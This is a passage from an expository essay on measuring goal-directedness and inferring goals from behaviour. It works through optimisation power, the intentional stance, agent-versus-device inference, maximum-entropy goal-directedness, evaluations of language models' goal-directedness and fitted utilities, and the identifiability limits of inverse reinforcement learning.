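| Random goal with a 1% chance of lasting | 1 | 11 | 121 |
| Lasting goal, 10% likely to be this position | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The explorer doesn't need to be confident that goals last. Even if there is only a 1% chance that they do, a second identical reading multiplies the odds by 11.

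Repeated readings of 417 are evidence that the wind isn't moving the dial. But a dial that has rusted in place at an unknown position produces the same readings as an agent with a lasting random goal, so the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses stays at 1 however often the explorer looks. The explorer could push the dial to see whether it returns to 417, but a spring would also make it return.

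### A machine with an unknown purpose

In a November 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked whether we could recognise an alien intelligence without any idea of what it ultimately wants. He imagined landing on a planet and finding a gleaming metal machine, with large currents running through its superconducting cables and dozens of gears turning in perfect mesh. He would conclude that an intelligence had made the machine, even without knowing what it was for. This seems to contradict his own account of optimisation as hitting a narrow target, since he wouldn't know what the target was.

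He answers that he can recognise solutions to intermediate problems. Gears carry force from one place to another, which is useful for many purposes if the force is easier to generate in one central place. Most random shapes would fail to mesh or fly apart when turned against each other. Metal is useful because it keeps its shape, so an agent whose goal stays the same can keep using the same device to pursue it.

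The calculation for the dial also works for the gears. Let W be the total prior probability of the goals that would lead an agent to build gears, and let p be the probability that gears arise by chance. The evidence ratio is W/p. Suppose the explorer considers 1,000 final goals equally likely, 300 of them would lead an agent to build gears, and p is one in a million. The ratio is then 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000, which is strong evidence of an agent. But those 300 goals are still equally likely, so the explorer doesn't know whether the agent wants to pump water or grind grain.

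This depends on the list containing orderly goals. Suppose instead that the agent wants one exact arrangement of the machine's atoms, and that every arrangement is equally likely to be the one it wants. Gears are then as rare among the agent's possible goals as among random arrangements, so W equals p and the ratio is 1.

Yudkowsky made the same point about an agent whose goals are as random as the snow on a television screen, and whose actions would look like snow too. If we expected no order in an alien's goals, we would have to consider dust on a desk as likely to be designed as a machine with gears. He concluded that when we think we have no hypothesis about the aliens' goals, we have a prior that favours regular ones. That prior would let us conclude that aliens like cheesecake if we saw them making it in many places and at many times, much as the explorer learns from repeated readings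 of the dial.

How strongly gears indicate an agent depends on which goals we consider likely, just as the list of convergent instrumental goals depends on how we count reward functions. Yudkowsky did not claim that every possible agent would have a use for gears.

### Watchmakers, beaches and instinct

A commenter warned Yudkowsky that he was close to restating the watchmaker argument. In its best-known version, the theologian William Paley argued that living things must have had a designer, just as a watch must have had a watchmaker. One reply was that living things are indeed highly optimised, and that the argument's mistake lay in its conclusion. An alien intelligence is a very different hypothesis from God, because we already know that the universe can produce intelligence.

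This reply justifies giving aliens higher prior odds, but it doesn't show that an intelligence made the machine. As another commenter noted, evolution has produced gears and electrical conductors on Earth without any intelligence. Both a designer and natural selection make meshing gears far more likely than chance does, so we can't use a high W/p to determine which produced them. A reader in a later discussion, *SEQ RERUN: Recognizing Intelligence*, suggested that alien "bees" might assemble such machines by instinct, as bees on Earth build hives. In that case, the reader would expect the machines to be rather similar. Finding varied machines, each suited to its own site, would therefore be evidence against instinct.

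Other commenters doubted that we can recognise design without guessing its purpose. A bomb is made to fly apart, so a machine that falls to pieces isn't necessarily badly made. A beach is made of durable, often nearly spherical grains, but it would be a mistake to see it as a machine of unknown purpose. These commenters argued that we can recognise artefacts only because we know what nature produces on its own.

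The explorer does need this knowledge, because p depends on it. But a comparison from the same discussion shows that p is not enough. Specifying the position of every grain in a pile of mud would take an enormous description, while a few sentences can specify a perfect twelve-sided salt crystal. Both exact arrangements are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But the crystal suggests a maker, because salt naturally forms cubes and somebody might well want such a simple shape, whereas it is very unlikely that anybody would want that exact arrangement of mud.

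### The cost of stating a goal

*Measuring Optimization Power* applies the same reasoning to message length. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence of heads and tails. To test whether a mind wanted exactly this sequence, Yudkowsky imagines sending somebody a description of what happened. Mentioning a mind is worthwhile only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is makes the whole message shorter.

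Listing the 30 results takes 30 bits. We could instead explain them by saying that a mind wanted this sequence and was able to get it. But specifying the sequence as the mind's goal also takes about 30 bits, and describing the mind takes some more, so the message becomes longer.

If the coin lands heads all 30 times, the goal has a much shorter description. "All heads" might take 5 bits, 25 fewer than listing the flips, but we also have to describe the mind. "The coin always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't need a mind, so a coin with two heads is the better explanation.

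A goal that takes b bits to state has, in effect, a prior probability of w = 2^(−b), and there are N = 2^30 possible sequences of 30 flips. The random-looking sequence takes about 30 bits to state, so w is about 2^(−30) and wN is about 1. All heads takes only 5 bits, so w is 2^(−5) and wN is 2^25, or about 34 million. This is strong evidence against a fair coin, but a coin with two heads explains the result as well as an agent aiming for heads does.

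Yudkowsky expects goals to explain a system better than mechanisms do when we can disturb the system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable, but can still predict a narrow final result. Suppose a dog's owner waits behind one of 32 gates, chosen at random for each run, and somebody rearranges the fences in the field between runs. We can't predict the dog's path, but it always arrives at its owner's gate. Listing the gates it reaches takes 5 bits per run, or 250 bits for 50 runs. If it takes 100 bits to describe a dog that wants to reach its owner, and anyone reading the description knows where the owner stood each time, the description is as long as the list after 20 runs and 150 bits shorter after 50. A mechanical description that predicted the gates equally well in fewer than 100 bits would still be better.

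The first 20 runs provide only enough evidence to justify the hypothesis. Yudkowsky describes this as spending some of the evidence on the claim that there is an optimiser, some on its target and some on its power. He calls whatever the hypothesis explains beyond that "epistemic profit".

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that behaviour can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this, but proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. A robot that only twitches is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program can predict its behaviour by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and chose whatever maximises a utility function rewarding the robot's actual twitches would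 be longer and no more accurate. As with Kosoy's measure, changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a constant, though that constant may be large.

The reply also allows a second standard, whether modelling the system as pursuing a goal saves a particular observer time or effort. For example, working out a chess program's next move from its source code would take far too long by hand, so most people would do better to ask what they would play if they wanted to win. A commenter objected that many people without technical training best understand a laptop as pursuing goals, and asked whether they should worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the second standard, which depends on what the observer knows. It doesn't affect the first, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge.

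### Why a small tail probability is not enough

Yudkowsky concluded in *Measuring Optimization Power* that highly optimised events are strong evidence of optimisation, since they would be very surprising without it. A commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimisation power is such a probability expressed in bits. Bayes' theorem instead requires the probabilities of the actual outcome with and without an optimiser.

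The commenter gave an example of an outcome that is unlikely to arise by chance but is still evidence against an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in this situation would exert at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10. Chance would do at least this well only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would never have stopped at 10 bits.

The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's conclusion would hold if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose its score is equally likely to fall in each one-bit range from 0 to 100, and that there are very many possible outcomes. An optimiser then scores between 10 and 11 bits with probability 1/100, and chance does so with probability 1/2,048, so the score is about 20 times as likely under an optimiser as under chance. Each additional bit doubles this ratio, so higher scores are stronger evidence, as Yudkowsky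 claimed. But a ratio of 20 is far below 1,024, and any score below 6 bits is evidence against an optimiser.

This calculation assumes we knew the optimiser's ranking of outcomes in advance. If we choose the ranking after seeing the outcome, we can always put that outcome first. Every coin sequence, including the random-looking one, would then score 30 bits. We have to multiply by the prior probability of the goal, about 2^(−30), which cancels the apparent evidence.

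### The intentional stance

The message-length test makes Dennett's intentional stance precise. Taking this stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, which uses the laws governing the system's parts, and the design stance, which uses what the system was built to do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

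Yudkowsky's test is relative to the observer in the same way. He pointed out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat humans as having goals, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. In an extract in the Lancaster University course text *The intentional stance*, Dennett grants that Martians with such minds might predict our whole future from physics. But he argues that if they did not also see us as intentional systems, they would miss perfectly objective patterns in our behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe.

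Dennett used compression to separate real patterns from bogus ones. In the Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and some groups of cells move across the grid like objects. Tracking these objects takes fewer bits than recording every cell, and this is a mathematical fact about the grid. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that how data scientists work in practice complicates this account and undermines the traditional case for real patterns.

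*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further by concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The premise is right, but some attributions of a goal are still better than others. If two observers agree on a prior and on the rival explanations, they can calculate whether treating the dog as wanting to reach its owner saves 150 bits or none. If they disagree about the prior, the same behaviour can count as evidence of an agent for only one of them.

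Instead of comparing explanations, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with it having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them to reach a certain goal. This is a real test if somebody specifies the beliefs and the goal beforehand. If the observer can choose them afterwards, some interpretation will always fit the behaviour, by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues.

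McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot identify which interpretations are better or more natural, which they consider a crucial missing component. They doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They suspect that the solution lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limits such as a small memory. Formal estimators of goal-directedness need a way to choose between interpretations, and finding one is harder if the agent may also be irrational.

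## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

A measure of goal-directedness needs a prior over goals. It also needs to allow for mistakes, because a real agent often falls short of its goal. Its score should stay the same when we rescale a utility function. The methods below meet these requirements in different ways.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. The paper calls a thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

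Let M_g be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to the observed actions, and M_d the probability that the device hypothesis gives to them. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon has a prior probability of 1/4 of being the goal. At each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

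Suppose the triangle takes ten steps towards the red balloon, and each is the only best action. The average of (1 − ε)^10 is 1/11, so with the prior of 1/4, the probability of these steps under the agent hypothesis is at least 1/44. If the triangle makes a mistake at one step, the average is instead that of ε(1 − ε)^9, which is 1/110. Dividing by the three wrong actions possible at that step and multiplying by the prior gives a probability of at least 1/1,320.

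A device knows only its last action and what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts. It has a separate habit for each context, and the observer starts with no idea what these habits are. If the device takes the same action all k times it meets a context, those actions get a probability of

6 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)).

For a device, ten identical steps in one context therefore have a probability of 1/286, so the ten steps to the red balloon favour an agent by at least 6.5 to 1. A route that requires more separate habits is stronger evidence for an agent. If five of the steps fall in one context and five in another, the device's probability drops to 1/3,136 and the odds rise to at least 71 to 1.

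The table shows the results for six routes. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Route | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 270 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
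| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | At least 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

(The wall-following scores differ by 25.46, but the posterior printed beside them implies a difference of 17.24. The odds in the table use the smaller figure.)

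The method can favour a hypothesis that predicts poorly, as the result for the random steps shows. Giving each action a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, better than either hypothesis. The odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device hypothesis predicted the random steps slightly better than the other hypothesis did.

As with the explorer's dial, whether the triangle that changes course counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior over goals, specifically on how long goals are assumed to last. The agent hypothesis scores 30.30 if the goal can change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal is fixed, it scores 92.14 and the device hypothesis wins easily.

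For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest a complexity prior, which assigns a weight of 2^(−n) to a device or utility function whose description takes n bits. But a device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis. They also consider penalising devices for computing time, but this creates the opposite problem. The agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest penalising goals more heavily too, for example with a weight of 2^(−2n), but behaviour alone doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

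The method uses a utility function only to find the best actions, so adding a constant to the function or multiplying it by a positive number has no effect. A constant utility function makes every action equally good, so it predicts nothing. The method also ignores how bad a mistake is, so stepping off a cliff counts the same as taking a slightly slow route. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

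### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition has no separate device hypothesis. It asks how much more complex a policy has to be than the goal and beliefs that explain it. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + B(ζ) + g.

Here C is complexity in bits, and B(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. Without B(ζ), an observer could explain any behaviour by attributing strange beliefs to the system, such as the belief that every other action leads to disaster.

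Program length alone is a poor measure of complexity here, because "find the best policy for this goal under these beliefs" is a short program once the goal and beliefs are written down, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Kosoy's main version therefore uses a weighted sum of the program's length, the memory used and the logarithm of the computing time. With suitable weights, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the sum as writing n bits into the program. She later noticed that program length is enough if the beliefs are uncomputable, as the standard prior is, because no program can then carry out the instruction.

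Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to state the rules of chess and the goal of winning, a certain player's beliefs add no further bits, and every program that wins as often as that player is at least 50,000 bits long. The player then has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 49,000 bits.

An observer could instead use a utility function that rewards exactly the moves this player makes. The player's own policy is one of the policies that do as well as the player, so g is at most C(π) − C(U). A short program can reproduce the policy from the utility function by always choosing the rewarded move, so C(π) is at most C(U) plus a small constant, and g is close to zero. The description of the goal now includes the 50,000 bits.

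A commenter thought that this wrapper defeated the definition, because every policy has such a utility function and so no policy could be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this limit holds only for the contrived function. The same player also serves the goal of winning at chess, which is much simpler than its policy. The definition requires only one pair of goal and beliefs that justifies the score, so it doesn't matter that a bad explanation also exists. A robot that only twitches can't score highly under any goal. If its program is 20 bits long, its score is at most 20.

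The definition needs no separate model of mistakes, because it measures how hard it is to match a player's actual level of play, even if that level is mediocre. It uses expected utilities only to check whether one policy does at least as well as another, so replacing U with 10U + 7 never changes the answer. Rescaling or shifting U by a constant with a million random digits would make the function longer to write down, but the observer can use the simplest equivalent version. Under a constant utility function, every policy does equally well, including the simplest, so such a function can't justify a high score. A player who skilfully loses every game can still score highly, because losing is also a simple goal.

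The definition is hard to apply because showing that a player scores 49,000 bits requires proving that no simpler program plays as well. Kosoy listed how much computation it takes to evaluate the measure as an open problem.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A method that researchers can run on small problems comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It scores a policy by how well the pursuit of a given utility function predicts its actions. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This policy has the highest entropy, meaning that its actions are as unpredictable as that level of success allows. It represents an agent that pursues the goal with a certain competence and has no other habits. The score is

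MEG(π) = max E_π[log m(action) − log(1/n)],

where m ranges over these most random policies and n is the number of available actions. The score is the average improvement over uniform guessing, and for several decisions the improvements add up.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the best action every time. The best prediction for this mouse also has an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, so

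e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8,

which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69. The score is

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 + log 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the most that one choice between two actions can earn.

If we replace the utility function u with 10u + 7, the two utilities become 17 and −3. Adding 7 multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying by 10 changes the best-fitting β from 0.69 to 0.069, but the predicted probabilities are still 80% and 20%, so the score is still 0.19. The score doesn't depend on the unit of utility because we search over β. If we fixed β at 1 instead, doubling the utilities would change the average log probability of the 80% mouse's actions from −0.53 to −0.82.

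Multiplying the utility function by a negative number also leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, because a policy with β = −0.69 predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental. They also suggest a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random and is better for testing whether the mouse wants the cheese. The unsigned score is better for testing whether the cheese matters to the mouse at all.

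A constant utility function always scores 0. It gives every policy the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform guessing, which is also the baseline for the score. This avoids the problem that all behaviour maximises a constant function. Any goal that a system cannot affect also scores 0. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object that a mouse searching for cheese in a maze without any then scores the same as one wandering about. But this is a limit on the evidence, since nothing either mouse does in that maze affects whether it gets cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal.

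When the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. It gives these functions no prior weights, so prior assumptions about the goal enter through the choice of class. If the class includes every function of the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use functions of other variables, such as the mouse's location. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

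They also prove that if a system's decisions affect one set of variables only through a second set, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the second set as towards the first. For example, an agent that affects next week's events only through tomorrow's is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in how the agent influences the nearer events that lead to it.

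The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but with probability 0.3 the wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. One experiment scored policies for goal-directedness when they take a random action with probability ε. The score for the known reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5 and 0.008 at ε = 0.9. When a neural network searched for the best utility function, the scores at the same values of ε were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

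The large gap at ε = 0.1 probably arises from how the method models mistakes. It assumes that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but these policies are as likely to step towards the cliff by mistake as in any other direction. If this explains the gap, the method underrates agents whose mistakes don't depend on the stakes, which are the agents that Orseau and colleagues' model fits.

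Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the known reward | Score when searching for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues expected the score for the known reward to fall as the task got easier, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, and it mostly did. The search over utility functions kept finding high scores because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so the policy looks like that of an agent that wants only those squares. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the known reward gave. The search can stop before it finds the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

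As with optimisation power, a perfect agent with an easy goal may score very low. An agent with 100 decisions can score far higher than one with a single decision. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if they differ in the first step and then spend their time in different places.

### Effort and ability in language models

A low score may mean that a system doesn't pursue the goal or that it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

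GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

Each term is an average return on the task. The measure is a normalised gain, so rescaling the returns doesn't change it, but its unit is the most this particular agent could have gained. The table compares the measure with maximum entropy goal-directedness in five cases, assuming the mouse could always find the cheese if it tried.

| Case | Maximum entropy score | Signed version | GD |
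|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to it 20% of the time | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.6 |
| Any mouse, with constant utility | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

If the second mouse has a poor sense of smell and can't do better than 80%, its GD rises from 0.6 to 1. The ratio therefore can't rank agents by intelligence, since a weak agent that does its best scores higher than a strong one that doesn't.

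Everitt and colleagues estimate a language model's abilities by splitting a larger task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate the tower task by adding the errors from this test to the true heights and picking the two blocks that look tallest. This lets them calculate how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the tower task as it did in the test.

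They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

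The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something more general than skill at one task. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The estimate assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the full task. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high. The test also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block many times.

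A model can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. If a mouse goes left because it wrongly believes the cheese is there, it is still pursuing the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging an agent's actions against its beliefs, not only against the true state of the environment. This requires evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

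### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover the utility function itself. They took 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

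To allow for inconsistent answers, they treat the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They fit the means and standard deviations to some of the choices and test the result on others. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge also tended to have more predictable preferences.

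Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in these models. The fit is good evidence that the answers have a consistent order, but weaker evidence that the models pursue these values elsewhere. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only 36.6% of the time, though larger models tended to do so more often.

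The choices do not determine the scale of the utilities. Adding 7 to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10, leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Whoever fits the model has to choose a zero and a unit, for example by giving the 500 means an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

One could instead use the randomness of the answers as the unit. Two outcomes are one unit apart if the model picks the better one 84% of the time, and two units apart if it picks it 98% of the time. But a model that answers more consistently would seem to have stronger preferences about everything, when its answers may only be less random. These utilities also need not agree with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which depend on choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by comparing the fitted utility of a gamble with the average utility of its prizes,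 and found smaller differences between the two in more capable models. The size of these differences also depends on the unit, so the trend is meaningful only if all the models' utilities are normalised in the same way.

Some comparisons between models don't require a common unit of utility. Mazeika and colleagues treat each model's utilities as a vector and measure the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors. They found that larger models have more similar utilities. Multiplying all of a model's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the cosine, but adding a constant to them can. Suppose one model gives three outcomes the utilities −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 1, 0 and −1. The cosine is −1, which correctly shows that their preferences are opposite. Adding 10 to every utility leaves those preferences unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.99. Shifting each model's utilities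 so that their average is 0 removes this problem, and the cosine then equals the correlation between the two models' utilities.

Exchange rates are safer still to compare, because they don't depend on the scale of a model's utility function. If a model is indifferent between one unit of one good and five of another, an observer can compare that rate with another model's. But no such comparison shows that one model wants an outcome more strongly than another does.

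The models may also interpret the same description differently. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable", because each model makes its own assumptions about the present state of the world. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. Choosing a common zero and unit would not correct this, since the models are valuing different changes, though Mazeika and colleagues report that it causes little distortion in practice.

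## Whether behaviour can separate goals from competence

Everitt and colleagues could measure how fully a language model used its abilities because they had set its task. When nobody knows the goal, an observer has to infer it from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how well the system pursues it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from choices. In one study it describes, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred the players' beliefs about their chances with different serves. In another, researchers assumed that travellers choose routes sensibly, and inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Researchers disagree about whether behaviour alone can reveal both a system's goal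 and its competence.

### Strength of preference and precision of choice

Suppose an agent chooses between options x and y with odds

P(x) / P(y) = e^(b(u(x) − u(y))).

MacDermott and colleagues' mouse followed the same rule, but they write β for b, which measures how precisely the agent chooses. If the agent picks x nine times as often as y, then b times the utility difference is log 9, or about 2.2. The observer learns only this product, which many combinations of b and utility difference could give.

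| u(x) − u(y) | b | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | Strongly prefers x but chooses carelessly |
| 0.22 | 10 | Slightly prefers x and chooses precisely |
| −2.2 | −1 | Prefers y but usually picks the wrong option |

As b grows, the same reversal of signs makes an agent that always maximises u indistinguishable from one that always minimises −u.

An observer who watches more choices can learn the shape of the utility function but not its unit. If the drinker with utilities 0, 3 and 4 has b = 0.5, the logarithm of the odds is 1.5 for coffee over milk and 0.5 for tea over coffee. An observer who trusts the rule can conclude that the difference in utility between milk and coffee is three times the difference between coffee and tea. But utilities of 0, 30 and 40 with b = 0.05 predict the same choice probabilities.

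Doubling the staple maker's utility function halves its b. The claim that the staple maker chooses more precisely than the paperclip maker therefore fails Suppes and Zinnes's test, as does a comparison of their average utilities. Comparing one agent at two times requires a weaker assumption. If a chess player picks the better of two moves with odds of 9 to 1 when rested and 3 to 1 when tired, her b has halved, provided she cares equally about winning in both states. If she cares half as much when tired, her b has not changed.

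In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show what an observer who knows b can infer from an agent that is still learning its own rewards. The agent applies the rule to its current estimates of those rewards. If its estimates improve fast enough, the observer can recover the reward of every action with an average error that shrinks towards zero. To estimate an action's reward, the observer takes the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it, subtracts the average of these logarithms over all actions, and divides the result by b. For two actions with frequencies of 90% and 10%, this gives rewards of 1.1 and −1.1 if b is 1, but 0.11 and −0.11 if b is 10. The assumed b sets the unit of these rewards, and requiring them to add up to a fixed number sets their zero.

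Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an observer who assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best action vanishes over time. In general, the agent's behaviour then reveals only which action is best. An agent that always takes the first action may greatly prefer it or may value all the actions equally. Mistakes are therefore useful evidence. If the rule is right, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the agent considers it.

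But what looks like a mistake may not be one. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons the observer can't see. A commuter who takes the bus nine days out of ten may take a taxi only when carrying a heavy bag. Then b reflects the observer's ignorance rather than the commuter's competence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds another source of apparent error. A fully rational person who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions and seem only partly rational. This kind of noise varies from one pair of options to another, so a researcher could look for it by checking whether a single b fits all the pairs.

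### The ambiguity that rationality limits

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it is ambiguous even if the agent is rational. Suppose a delivery robot uses a lift and ends every day at its charger on the ground floor. If we add 5 points to its reward for going up and subtract 5 for going down, the changes cancel by the end of the day, so the best route stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind.

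The adjustment matters if the surroundings change. Suppose the robot gets the 5 points for pressing the "up" button, and the lift breaks. Only a robot with the adjusted reward would then press the button all day, so watching the robot would help to distinguish the two rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant.

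Other recent results also depend on an assumed link between rewards and choices. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves that people's choices can determine their values up to a constant even if they misunderstand what an AI is doing. This requires that the observer's model of their beliefs covers the true one and meets a further technical condition. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes approximately optimal players. Even then, a player with three actions reveals at most two independent numbers, too few to determine a reward with three unknown weights. The paper therefore looks for a reward that predicts approximately the same best responses instead of trying to recover the exact one.

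### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong ask what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming that it is rational. They describe an agent by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, as the architecture F did, and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To make inference as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

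They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

Suppose a machine makes staples from Monday to Thursday and jams itself every Friday. All the pairs in the table produce this behaviour.

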